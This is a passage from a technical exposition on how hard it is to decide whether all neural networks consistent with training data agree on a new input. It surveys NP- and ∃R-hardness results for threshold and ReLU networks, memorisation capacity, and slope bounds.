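In Blum and Rivest's network, the output unit is a threshold unit with adjustable weights, so it can compute an OR of the hidden units as well as an AND. Allowing an OR would invalidate the proof, because the rule "the sum is at most 0.5 or at least 1.5" fits every example and accepts the origin whether or not the sets can be split.

Blum and Rivest block this with three extra inputs, y₁, y₂ and y₃, which are 0 on all the examples so far, and six extra examples in which the original n inputs are all 0. The six examples have these values of (y₁, y₂, y₃):

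- (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have the label +.
- (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) have the label −.

Together with the origin, there are now three positive points on this small cube. A network whose output is an OR of two half-spaces would need each positive point to lie in at least one of them, and both half-spaces would have to reject all four negative points. With three positive points and two half-spaces, one half-space would have to accept two of the positive points. But every pair of positive points has the same midpoint as a pair of negative points:

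- (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) share theirs with (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1).
- (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) share theirs with (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).
- (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) share theirs with (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1).

A half-space that accepts both positive points also accepts their midpoint, and so accepts at least one of the two negative points. This rules out an OR and a single half-space. A threshold unit with two inputs cannot compute "exactly one of the two", so only an AND is left, possibly with one of the half-spaces reversed.

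If the sets can be split, an AND of two half-spaces can still fit all the points. We add y₁ + y₂ − y₃ to the score of one half-space and subtract it from the score of the other. The first half-space then rejects (0, 0, 1), the second rejects the other three negative points, and both accept the positive points.

Removing the origin from the training set takes away one of the three positive points, and the cube no longer forces an AND, because each half-space in an OR could take one of the two that remain. The disagreement argument survives this. It concerns only networks that label the origin +, and any such network fits the full training set, where the output must act as an AND. We do need a new f0, because the old rule accepts (1, 1, 1). These two half-spaces work:

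- x₁ + … + xₙ + y₁ + y₂ + y₃ ≥ 1.5
- y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1.5

The second one rejects (1, 1, 1), the first rejects all the other negative examples, and both accept every positive example. The first also rejects the origin, so f0 labels it −. The disagreement question is therefore also NP-complete for the full three-unit network when a trained network is given.

### Approximate fits and larger classes

In machine learning, people rarely insist on a perfect fit, and an approximate one might be easier to find. But according to a result in *On the Computational Benefit of Multimodal Learning* (2023), even if we know that two half-spaces fit all the data, no polynomial-time algorithm can find two that fit slightly more than half of it, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. This result doesn't carry over to the disagreement question when we have f0, because f0 already fits every training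 example and gets only the label we want to try on the new input wrong. We therefore already have a nearly perfect fit, but it doesn't show whether another network fits the training data and disagrees with f0 on the new input.

Blum and Rivest also suggest looking for a different network or input encoding that makes training easy. This works for one of their own examples, a network whose output unit is on when exactly one of its two hidden units is on. They report that fitting this network remains NP-complete when inputs can take three values. But a single threshold unit that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can fit any data this network can, and a linear program finds its weights.

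If we only need some model that fits the data, we can use the easier class instead of the harder one, but switching classes changes the disagreement question. The threshold unit with products can produce any labelling of finitely many points that the original network can. The two linear programs for this larger class therefore give an outer bound on the original class's disagreement region.

### An extra input makes any fitting problem a disagreement problem

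The origin argument depends on the details of one small network. A more general argument covers fully connected networks of any depth, in which every unit of the first hidden layer receives every input.

Suppose we want to know whether some network of a given architecture fits a set of examples, at least two of which, x₁ and x₂, have different labels. (If all the labels are the same, a constant output fits them.) We add an extra input coordinate to the network, which is 0 in every training example. The new input we test for disagreement is (x₁, 1), which is x₁ with the extra coordinate set to 1.

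If no network fits the original examples, no network fits the extended ones either, since the extra input is always 0 there. The version space is empty and there is no disagreement. Now suppose some network does fit. A unit in its first layer, with weights w and constant b, computes w·x + b. Give this unit a weight v on the extra input. The choice of v has no effect on the training data, but on the new input the unit computes

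w·x₁ + v + b.

The later layers receive only the first layer's outputs. If v = 0 in every unit, these outputs are the same as on x₁, so the network gives the new input the label of x₁. If v = w·(x₂ − x₁) in every unit, the sum becomes w·x₂ + b and the outputs are the same as on x₂, so the network gives the new input the label of x₂. Both networks fit the data, but they disagree on the new input.

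The new input therefore lies in the disagreement region exactly when the original examples can be fitted, so a fast algorithm for the disagreement question would also solve the consistency problem quickly. The argument doesn't depend on the function that the units apply, so it holds for threshold, sigmoid and ReLU units. It does require each first-layer unit to have its own weight on the extra input, and that weight must be free to take the value w·(x₂ − x₁). Convolutional networks don't meet the first condition because their units share weights.

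In the other direction, Lemma 39 of El-Yaniv and Wiener reduces a disagreement question with two labels to two consistency problems. So for fully connected networks, the data-only form and fitting are equally hard, apart from the extra input and the second call to a fitting procedure. By Guo's theorem, for instance, fitting an AND of k half-spaces is NP-complete when k is part of the problem, even for points in three dimensions. The disagreement question for that class is therefore NP-hard with only four inputs. If the numbers of inputs and half-spaces are both fixed, the problem becomes polynomial, because a half-space can divide N points in only about N^d ways with d inputs, and a computer can try every combination.

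Of the two arguments, only the origin argument shows hardness for the trained-network form, where we are given f0. The second argument fails there because we already know from f0 that the examples can be fitted, and changing the weights on the extra input as described immediately produces a witness.

The construction also produces disagreement on ordinary data. Suppose the new input x is not an *affine combination* of the training inputs, meaning a weighted sum of them whose weights, possibly negative, add up to 1. Then some function g·z + h is 0 at every training input z and 1 at z = x, so it can replace the extra input. Given one consistent network, we add v·(g·z + h) to the score of each first-layer unit, where v = w·(x₂ − x) and w is the unit's weight vector. The network still fits the data and now gives x the label of x₂. We can choose any training example as x₂, so consistent networks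 disagree on x however small the architecture is.

Checking whether x is an affine combination of the training inputs only requires solving a system of linear equations. With 500 training images of 784 pixels each, the affine combinations span at most 499 of the 784 dimensions, so a typical new image lies outside them and the answer is "yes". The closer x lies to the affine combinations, the larger the change in weights has to be, so a limit on the weights can rule out this disagreement. This argument does not apply to the origin in Blum and Rivest's construction, because the origin equals e₁ + e₂ − (e₁ + e₂), an affine combination of three training inputs whenever {1, 2} is on the list.

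Any hardness result for fitting a fully connected network now gives a hardness result for disagreement. This includes the results for ReLU networks. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) summarises these as showing that training is NP-hard in a fixed number of dimensions and ∃R-complete with a single hidden layer.

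## ReLU and deep networks: how hard the question becomes

For small threshold networks, the disagreement question is in NP because once we know which half-space rejects each negative example, only linear inequalities remain. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output has a similar property. When a hidden unit feeds several outputs, unknown weights multiply one another, and the question can move from NP into ∃R, the class of problems about whether polynomial equations have real solutions. Most published results concern the consistency problem, and the extra-input argument extends them to the data-only form for fully connected networks.

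### One output: choose the active units, then solve linear programs

A network with d inputs, k hidden ReLU units and one output computes

a₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₖ·max(0, wₖ·x + bₖ).

The unknown aⱼ multiplies the unknown wⱼ, but we can move any positive factor inside the max. We can therefore assume that every aⱼ is 1 or −1, which leaves 2ᵏ choices. Next, we choose which units are *active* on each training example, meaning that their weighted sum is at least 0. The remaining conditions on the weights are linear:

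- wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ ≥ 0 if unit j is active on example i, and ≤ 0 if it is not
- the sum of aⱼ(wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ) over the active units equals yᵢ.

The signs and the lists of active units form a short proof that a fit exists, so the consistency problem is in NP.

With n examples and k units, there are 2ⁿᵏ ways to choose which units are active on each example, but a flat boundary can split n points in d dimensions in only about nᵈ ways. Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee used this in 2018 to design an algorithm that runs in time 2ᵏ·nᵈᵏ·poly(L), where L is the number of bits in the data. In *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2023), Brand, Ganian and Rocton point out that the original argument gives the wrong number of splits for some data sets and includes no method for listing them. They supply a method based on the fact that at most d of the points are enough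 to determine each split.

The same enumeration answers the disagreement question. We also choose which units are active on the new input x, and for each choice two linear programs find the smallest and largest output at x. For example, the earlier network has one input, one hidden unit and a constant added at the output, and it must output 0 at input 0 and 1 at input 1. Its hidden unit can split these two inputs and the new input 2 in six ways.

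| Inputs on which the unit is active | Outputs at x = 2 that consistent networks can give |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 or more |
| 0, 1 and 2 | exactly 2 |
| 0 and 1 | from 1 to 2 |
| 0 | exactly 1 |
| 2, or none | no network fits |

Together, the rows give the exact range: every number from 1 upwards. The earlier argument about rising and falling gave only the lower end.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. For 100 examples and three hidden units, 2ᵏ·nᵈᵏ is 8 trillion with two inputs and 8 × 10⁶⁰ with ten.

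### Two inputs are enough to make it hard

Arora and colleagues asked whether the number of hidden units could be kept out of the exponent of the running time when the number of inputs is fixed. Froese and Hertrich (2024), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, prove that it cannot unless P equals NP, because deciding whether k ReLU units can fit a data set exactly is NP-hard even with two inputs and one output.

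Their proof uses a function they call a levee, which is 0 everywhere except along a straight stripe, where it rises to 1, stays there and falls back to 0. Four ReLU units can produce it. With t = x₂ − s·x₁, the levee is

max(0, t + 2) − max(0, t + 1) − max(0, t − 1) + max(0, t − 2).

The number s sets the direction of the stripe. Froese and Hertrich place 13 training points on a line across the stripe, nine on each of two nearby parallel lines, and a few more with target 0 further away. Four units can fit all of these points only by forming a levee in one of ℓ directions chosen in advance. Froese and Hertrich combine many such choices of direction to encode an NP-complete puzzle, which is to mark variables true or false so that every listed triple contains exactly one true variable. The number of hidden units grows with the size of the puzzle, but the network always has two inputs.

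The data-only disagreement question is NP-hard for ReLU networks with three inputs and one output, by the extra-input argument. It is also in NP, because a list of signs and active units for each of the two networks is a short proof that they disagree.

The trained-network form needs a separate argument, and a direct connection from an input to the output provides one. Suppose we want to know whether k ReLU units can fit the examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). We give the network one more input t, connected straight to the output with weight μ. Each example becomes the input (xᵢ, t = yᵢ) with target 0. If g(x) is the part of the output that comes from the ReLU units, a consistent network satisfies

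g(xᵢ) + μ·yᵢ = 0 for every i.

A network whose weights are all 0 fits these examples, so we can use it as f0. The new input is (x₁, t = y₁ + 1). On this input, a consistent network outputs g(x₁) + μ·y₁ + μ = μ, while f0 outputs 0. A consistent network therefore disagrees with f0 exactly when μ ≠ 0, and then g divided by −μ fits the original examples. Conversely, if a network g fits the original examples, setting μ = −1 gives a consistent network that disagrees with f0.

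For ReLU networks with one such direct connection, the disagreement question remains NP-complete with three inputs even if we already have a trained network. As in the threshold construction, f0 is the same for every puzzle, so it doesn't help solve any of them.

### Few units and many inputs

Fixing the number of hidden units, k, instead of the number of inputs doesn't make the problem easy either. Froese and Hertrich credit Goel, Klivans, Manurangsi and Reichman (2021) with proving that exact fitting is NP-hard for every fixed k of at least 2 and takes polynomial time for k = 1.

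Froese and Hertrich then ask how the running time must depend on d. An algorithm with running time f(d)·nᶜ, where c doesn't depend on d, might still be usable when d is small, even if f grows very fast. Problems with such an algorithm form the class FPT. *W[1]-hard* problems are at least as hard as finding k points that are all joined to one another in a graph with n points. Most researchers believe that W[1]-hard problems have no such algorithm. Froese and Hertrich prove that exact fitting with four ReLU units is W[1]-hard when d is the parameter. Since the extra-input argument adds only one input, the data-only disagreement question is W[1]-hard too.

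Networks required to compute a convex function, one that only bends upwards, are an exception. Froese and Hertrich can decide in time 2^O(k²d)·poly(k, L) whether such a network can fit the data exactly. For a fixed number of inputs, the number of hidden units no longer appears in the exponent of n.

### Approximate fits

Most people don't need an exact fit, but allowing errors can make the problem harder. Fitting a single ReLU unit exactly is easy, but deciding whether its total error can be brought down to a given amount is NP-hard. Froese and Hertrich report this hardness result, citing Goel and colleagues and Dey and colleagues.

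The difficulty comes from the flat side of the unit, where the output is 0. In an exact fit with output max(0, z), an example with a positive target y requires z = y, and an example with target 0 requires z ≤ 0, so all the conditions are linear. If we limit only the total error, an example with a small positive target may sit on the flat side and add to the error. We then have to choose which examples with positive targets to put there.

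Setting a separate tolerance for each example avoids this choice. When y ≥ 0, max(0, z) is within ε of y exactly when z ≤ y + ε and, if y > ε, also z ≥ y − ε. These conditions are linear, so two linear programs again give the exact range of outputs on a new input. If we instead limit the total error, the disagreement question is NP-hard even for a single ReLU unit, by the same argument as for half-spaces with k errors.

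Froese and Hertrich also note that their exact-fit results rule out approximation within any multiplicative factor, since any factor times zero is zero. They leave open whether allowing a small additive error helps when the number of inputs to the network is fixed. Goel and colleagues prove hardness results for additive error, but with a growing number of inputs.

### Two outputs: the equations contain products

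A hidden unit that feeds two outputs has two outgoing weights. We can move the size of one inside the max, but the ratio r between the two remains outside. If the unit adds max(0, z) to the first output, it adds r·max(0, z) to the second. The unknown r then multiplies the unknown weights in z, so choosing the active units no longer leaves a linear program.

Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, first showed how hard such problems can be. They start from an ∃ℝ-complete problem that asks for real numbers satisfying a list of equations of the form x + y = z or x·y = 1. Training data can easily impose the product equations. If an input reaches an output only through one hidden unit that passes its sum on unchanged, the training example "input 1, target 1" forces the two weights on the path to multiply to 1. Even equations this simple can require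 irrational numbers. For example, x·y = 1 and y + y = x together force x to be √2 or −√2.

Abrahamsen and colleagues prove that fitting is ∃R-complete for networks with one hidden layer and three outputs, even when every input and target is 0 or 1. These networks have linear units, and the hardness depends on leaving out some of the connections. With all connections present, a network of linear units computes a linear map of limited rank, and Brand and colleagues note that explicit formulas give the best fit.

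Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues removed this restriction in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022). Exact fitting is ∃ℝ-complete for fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs, even when the training data have only 13 different targets. The proof also uses levees, but it stores a variable's value in the steepness of a levee's sides, which can be any real number in a range. Froese and Hertrich instead store a choice in the direction of the stripe.

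Bertschinger and colleagues also prove that for any *algebraic number* (a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients), some training set of rational numbers forces the weights to involve that number. Some data sets can therefore be fitted exactly, but not with rational weights alone. A witness with irrational weights can't be written as a list of finite decimals, and checking it takes symbolic algebra.

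These results extend to the data-only disagreement question. The extra-input argument shows that it is ∃R-hard for fully connected networks with three inputs and two outputs. It also lies in ∃R, because we can write the equations for two networks with separate unknown weights and require both to fit the data and their outputs on x to differ.

The networks of Abrahamsen and colleagues are not fully connected, so we add the extra input differently. We connect it only to a new output, and set both to 0 in every training example. On a new example where the extra input is 1, the new output equals the weight on that connection, which can take any value without affecting the fit to the training data. Networks that fit the training data therefore disagree on this example exactly when at least one such network exists.

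As before, adding a free extra input shows nothing about the trained-network form. The direct-connection argument doesn't extend to two outputs either, because a witness could have a non-zero μ for only one output and would then have to fit only that output's targets.

∃R-completeness matters in practice because general-purpose solvers can handle many large NP-complete problems, but Bertschinger and colleagues know of no such tool for ∃R-complete ones. Existing exact methods take time at least exponential in the number of unknowns. Abrahamsen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the problem of finding the smallest square that can hold eleven squares of side 1 without overlap. A formula of modest size expresses the problem, but as of 2021 mathematicians knew only that the smallest square's side is between about 3.79 and 3.88.

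The problem may be even harder for networks with sigmoid units. The sigmoid formula contains an exponential, which polynomial equations cannot express directly, so Abrahamsen and colleagues could not place the fitting problem for these networks in ∃R.

Abrahamsen and colleagues regard their result as only an indication of practical difficulty, partly because people rarely need an exact optimum. If a consistent network only has to come strictly within a tolerance of each target, small enough changes to its weights keep it within that tolerance. So whenever a witness exists, one with rational weights also exists, although it may need a great many digits. Bertschinger and colleagues think rounding might place approximate fitting in NP, but know of no proof.

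### Weights with a limited number of digits

Computers store weights in 32 bits or fewer, so hardness that comes from irrational weights may not matter in practice. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) study the fitting problem when the total number of bits in the weights is at most a fixed polynomial in the length of the input. This limit keeps every witness short, but whether a witness is easy to check depends on the type of units in the network.

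Multiplying a number by an 8-bit weight adds about 8 bits, so a value passing through 20 ReLU layers grows by roughly 160 bits, plus a few for adding up the units in each layer. A unit that squares its input instead doubles the number of bits. Squaring 3 twenty times in a row gives a number with about 1.7 million bits, and each further squaring doubles that.

For deep networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear units, Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that fitting with bounded weights is NP-complete. The disagreement question with bounded weights is also in NP, because we can check in polynomial time whether two given networks fit all the examples and disagree on x. It is NP-hard too, because if two-layer networks can fit the hard training sets of Froese and Hertrich, they can do so using weights with polynomially many digits. A large enough limit on the length of the weights therefore doesn't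 change which of those training sets can be fitted.

For deep networks whose units compute a polynomial of degree 2 or more, the problem is *#P-hard*, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would let us quickly count the solutions of any problem in NP. Problems in NP themselves require only deciding whether a solution exists. If this problem were in NP, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that extends NP, would collapse to its second level, which few complexity theorists expect.

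The proof uses an unusual loss function that reads one chosen binary digit of the network's output. Doron-Arad and Mossel obtain a somewhat weaker result with the standard hinge loss. The difficulty remains even if every intermediate value stays below a constant, since a small number can have as many digits as a large one. Rounding every unit's output to a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does, removes the difficulty, and running the network takes polynomial time again.

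An earlier paper, *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* (Doron-Arad, 2024), restricts the weights even more. Each weight has a list of allowed values, which can include only 0, 1 and −1. For deep networks with one input and one output, the fitting problem is not in NP under two assumptions. The first is the Constructive Univariate Radical Conjecture, an unproved statement about how compactly arithmetic circuits can represent a one-variable polynomial with its repeated factors removed. The second is that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Adding the extra output described above extends the result to the data-only disagreement question.

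In the two-output ReLU case, each weight can be hard to write down, but checking the fit takes few arithmetic steps. In Doron-Arad's networks, a witness is a list of 0s, 1s and −1s, but running the network is hard. A similar difficulty arises in PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications starting from 1 ends in a positive number. The final number may have exponentially many digits, and according to Schaefer and colleagues, the best known upper bound for the problem is a class expected to be far above NP.

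The units in Doron-Arad's networks multiply and divide, so the result does not apply to ReLU networks. A deep ReLU network with weights from a finite list takes polynomial time to run, so its fitting problem is in NP.

Restricting weights to a finite list makes some very small problems hard. Doron-Arad proves that fitting is then NP-hard even with a single training example, one input and one layer of linear hidden units, a case that is trivial with real weights. To see how this can happen, suppose each hidden unit can contribute either 0 or one particular number to the output. Fitting the example then means choosing some of these numbers so that they add up to the target, which is the NP-complete *subset sum* problem.

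### Networks of a fixed size

The hard ReLU cases above all let the number of hidden units or the number of inputs grow. If both are fixed, Arora and colleagues' algorithm takes polynomial time for one hidden layer and one output. Brand and colleagues extend this to networks with several layers and outputs, provided that each hidden unit feeds only one other unit. For d inputs and w other units, their algorithm takes time

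n^O(d·w·2^w) · poly(L).

The algorithm moves the sizes of the outgoing weights inward one layer at a time until only their signs are left, then enumerates which units are active, layer by layer. With d = 2 inputs and w = 5 other units, d·w·2^w is 320.

We can rewrite any ReLU network in this form, with the same depth, by copying each unit that feeds several others. The copies can have different weights, so the new architecture can compute every function the original can, and possibly more. Therefore, if all networks of the new architecture that fit the training data agree on x, so do all such networks of the original architecture.

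Brand and colleagues describe the complexity of training other ReLU networks of constant size as wide open. The yes-or-no version doesn't seem to be open, though, because an argument they use for linear units also works for ReLU units.

The consistency problem for a ReLU network of any fixed size is in P. The weights and constants are the unknowns, and their number is fixed. The network fits a training example exactly when one of the at most 2^w patterns of active units holds and the output under that pattern equals the target. For each pattern, these conditions are polynomial equations and inequalities whose degree is at most the number of layers. When the number of unknowns and the degree are fixed, methods from real algebraic geometry can decide whether all the examples can be fitted in time polynomial in the length of the conditions. The disagreement question is also in P, because it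 needs only twice as many unknowns.

This has no practical use. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output has 25 weights and constants, and the exponent of n grows in proportion to that number. Even if the exponent were exactly 25, a thousand examples would require 10⁷⁵ steps.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removes

Several published results on training also give lower bounds on running time, most of which assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each an OR of three variables or their negations. The hypothesis is that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

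In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is a polynomial times 2^O(n·log log n/√(log n)), which is eventually smaller than 2^(cn) for every c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains an independent refutation.

Three of the bounds on training lose their support:

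- Froese and Hertrich used ETH to exclude exact-fitting algorithms with running time g(d, k)·n^o(d)·poly(L), where the exponent of n grows more slowly than d.
- Brand and colleagues call their running time essentially optimal for a single unit, on the strength of a similar bound that also assumed ETH.
- Doron-Arad used ETH to exclude algorithms with running time f(k)·N^o(k/log k) for weights from finite lists, where k is the number of units in the widest layer and N is the length of the problem.

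The bounds may still be true. As Computational Complexity points out, refuting a hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false, and this refutation doesn't provide a faster training algorithm.

The NP-hardness, ∃R-hardness and #P-hardness results still hold, because they are reductions between problems and never used ETH. The W[1]-hardness results also still hold, but their implications for running time depend on the assumption that FPT and W[1] are different classes. ETH implies this assumption, so it used to be a reason to believe it. *Confronting Intractability via Parameters* (2011) states more exactly that ETH is equivalent to FPT being different from M[1], a class that lies between FPT and W[1]. The refutation of ETH therefore makes FPT equal to M[1], but W[1] could still be larger.

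*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) replaces ETH with the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1] and recovers some of the lost bounds for problems on graphs and set systems. For exact fitting with four ReLU units, this assumption still rules out a running time of f(d)·n³, or f(d) times any other fixed power of n, but unlike ETH it gives no reason to rule out n^√d.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) proposes a different replacement, the Satisfiability Hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. Roughly, the hypothesis allows satisfiability algorithms to have an exponent slightly smaller than n, as the new algorithm does, but not as small as n^0.99.

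The new algorithm doesn't speed up the search for a witness either. It applies to 3-SAT and its versions with longer clauses, and translating another NP problem into 3-SAT usually adds so many variables that the gain disappears. Even for 3-SAT, the gain is out of reach in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the version with the best bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

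## Large networks can always disagree unless their weights or slopes are bounded

The ReLU networks in the hard cases are too small, or have too few connections, to fit any labels we choose. When a network is large enough to do so, the disagreement question is easy because the answer is always "yes". Suppose a class of networks can fit any labels on any n + 1 distinct points. Given n training examples and a new input x, some network in the class fits the examples and gives x the label +1, and another fits them and gives x the label −1. Every input outside the training set therefore lies in the disagreement region, whatever the training labels are.

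### How large a network has to be

One hidden layer of N ReLU units can fit any targets on N distinct points. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) gives a short proof:

- Choose a direction a along which the points have different positions a·z. Almost any direction works. Number the points in order of position, p₁ < p₂ < … < p_N.
- Let unit j output max(0, a·z − bⱼ), with b₁ below p₁ and each later bⱼ at or above pⱼ₋₁ but below pⱼ. Point i then gives a non-zero value only in units 1 to i.
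- Choose the outgoing weights in order. The output on the first point depends only on the first weight. Each later point brings in one new weight, and some value of it hits the target whatever the earlier units contribute.

The network has 2N + d weights when each point has d numbers. In the earlier example, where the output must be 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, the recipe gives the network max(0, x) + (v − 2)·max(0, x − 1), which outputs v at x = 2 for any number v. Setting v = −1 gives the witness max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1).

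*Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) proves that a single hidden layer with fewer than N − 2 ReLU units is too small to fit every data set of N points.

But the disagreement question doesn't require fitting every labelling. We only need to fit the true labels and change one output, and three extra units can do that. Let t = a·z − a·x be the position of an input z relative to x, and let δ be smaller than the gap between x and any training input along this direction. Then

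[max(0, t + δ) − 2·max(0, t) + max(0, t − δ)] / δ

is a narrow bump, equal to 1 at x and 0 on every training example. Adding c times the bump to a consistent network changes its output at x by c and leaves the training outputs alone. So if k fully connected ReLU units in one hidden layer can fit the data, networks with k + 3 units disagree on every new input. The question can be hard only when the network is within two units of the smallest size that fits, and finding that size is itself the hard fitting problem.

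Deeper networks need far fewer units to fit arbitrary labels. The *memorisation capacity* of an architecture is the largest N for which it can fit any labels on any N distinct points. Yun and colleagues prove that two hidden layers of about 2√N units each are enough for N points. With a third hidden layer to handle the classes, a network with layers of 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units could fit any labelling of a million images into 1,000 classes. These networks still have more than N weights, because every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

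Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, reduce the number of weights to about √N, ignoring logarithmic factors, for points at least δ apart. Their network is 12 units wide and about √N layers deep. It projects the points onto a line, divides them into about √N groups, and stores the positions and labels of each group as the binary digits of two very long numbers. Later layers read these digits block by block, find the position that matches the input, and output its label. The size grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so even a new input very close to a training example needs few extra layers. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, extend the construction to other shapes, where doubling the width roughly halves the depth.

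The narrow network uses fewer weights, but each one needs about √N bits. Weights stored in T bits can produce at most 2ᵀ different networks, and N points can be labelled with two classes in 2ᴺ ways, so the weights need at least N bits in total to fit every labelling. With 32-bit weights, a million points need at least 31,250 weights. Vardi and colleagues note that if the points can be arbitrarily close together, the number of weights has to grow in proportion to N, even if each weight can have unlimited digits.

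Networks in ordinary use exceed these sizes, and ordinary training can find the fits. One image classifier in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* has 1.65 million weights and was trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With random labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on new ones, about what guessing would give. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 85.75% on new images.

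Cohn and colleagues observed in 1994 that for a network with many hidden units, the disagreement region can cover the whole input space until the network has already learned the task well. Choosing examples from the region may then start to help only after the network no longer needs it. They suggested using probabilities over the models to measure how useful each query would be, since a point in the region may divide the consistent models evenly or separate only a few from the rest.

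### Separately trained networks agree more than capacity suggests

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested whether convolutional networks that fit the same data disagree on new inputs, as we might expect if capacity were all that mattered. Convolutional networks apply small shared filters across an image. They trained 20 of these networks on the full CIFAR-10 training set, each with three convolutional layers of 128, 256 and 512 channels and a hidden layer of 1,024 units. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. Training stopped once all 20 fitted the training set almost perfectly, or after 100 passes through the data.

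Attri and Guth then trained 20 more networks on the same images with one shared set of random labels, and another 20 on images made of random pixels. They measured disagreement on an image as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. On their scale, the difference is 0 if all networks predict the same probabilities, and 10 if every network is certain but their answers are spread evenly over the ten classes.

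With true labels, disagreement stayed low on both training and test images. With random labels, the networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but they disagreed more strongly on test images as they grew more confident. The label they predicted for a given test image varied evenly over the ten classes as the starting weights changed. With random pixels, disagreement on new inputs came close to that of 20 networks picking classes independently.

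These results don't shrink the disagreement region. An architecture that can fit random labels on 50,000 images can almost certainly fit the true labels plus one wrong label on a test image. Ordinary training probably reaches only a small part of the version space when the labels follow a pattern. *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (2018) proves something similar for networks with one hidden layer. If the starting weights and the training steps are vanishingly small, training ends in one of a finite set of functions that depends on the data but not on the size of the network.

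For a large network, it is therefore more useful to ask whether all consistent networks in a restricted set agree on x. A bump that changes the output by c within a distance δ needs a slope of at least c/δ and correspondingly large weights, so limiting slopes or weights excludes the narrowest bumps. For several such limits, a computer can find the exact range of outputs that the remaining networks can give at x.

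### Limiting the slope

A function has slope at most L if its outputs on any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. Suppose such a function fits the training data exactly, and let dᵢ be the distance from x to the training input xᵢ. Each example then confines the output at x to the range from yᵢ − L·dᵢ to yᵢ + L·dᵢ, and all these limits hold at once:

max(yᵢ − L·dᵢ) ≤ f(x) ≤ min(yᵢ + L·dᵢ).

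Take f(0) = 1, f(4) = −1 and the new input x = 0.5, which is 0.5 from the first example and 3.5 from the second.

| L | Range allowed by f(0) = 1 | Range allowed by f(4) = −1 | Range at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 to 1.25 | −2.75 to 0.75 | exactly 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −4.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 to 2.5 | −11.5 to 9.5 | −0.5 to 2.5 |

With L = 1, all consistent functions are positive at 0.5, so they agree on the sign. With L = 3 they disagree, and the change happens at L = 2.

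For every value in the range, some consistent function takes that value at the new input. The upper end is the value of the function that assigns to any input z the smallest of the numbers yᵢ + L·(distance from z to xᵢ). This function has slope at most L, and it passes through every training example if any function with slope at most L does. The same holds for the function that gives the lower end, which assigns to z the largest of the numbers yᵢ − L·(distance from z to xᵢ). Weighted averages of the two functions give every value in between.

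ReLU networks can also reach the ends. According to *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022), a ReLU network with on the order of d weights can compute the distance to a fixed point, measured as the largest difference in any one coordinate. ReLU networks can also compute minimums, because min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b). A network with on the order of n·d weights can therefore compute the upper function exactly.

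With straight-line distance, the upper function is curved, so no ReLU network can reproduce it everywhere. But the network only has to match it at x and the training inputs. We can therefore replace the distance from z to xᵢ with the largest of the numbers |e·(z − xᵢ)|, where e runs over the unit vectors pointing from xᵢ to x and to the other training inputs. This replacement never exceeds the straight-line distance and equals it when z is x or a training input. So the range is exact for ReLU networks that have slope at most L and are large enough for this construction. For a smaller architecture, it is an outer bound.

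The data give a minimum for L, the steepest slope between any two examples (0.5 in the table), but no amount of data can show that a given L is large enough, so whoever asks the question has to choose it. Instead of choosing L, one can report the value at which the answers start to differ, which here is 2, four times the minimum.

A bound on the slope can also rule out less disagreement than it seems to. If the targets are +1 and −1, all consistent functions with slope at most L agree on the sign within a distance 1/L of any training example, and they disagree on inputs further than that from every example. Let D be the distance between the closest two examples with opposite labels. Then L must be at least 2/D to fit the data, so the functions are only guaranteed to agree within D/2 of an example, at most. If the training set contains two nearly identical images with opposite labels, D is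 tiny and the functions disagree on almost all other images.

### Limiting the norm in a kernel class

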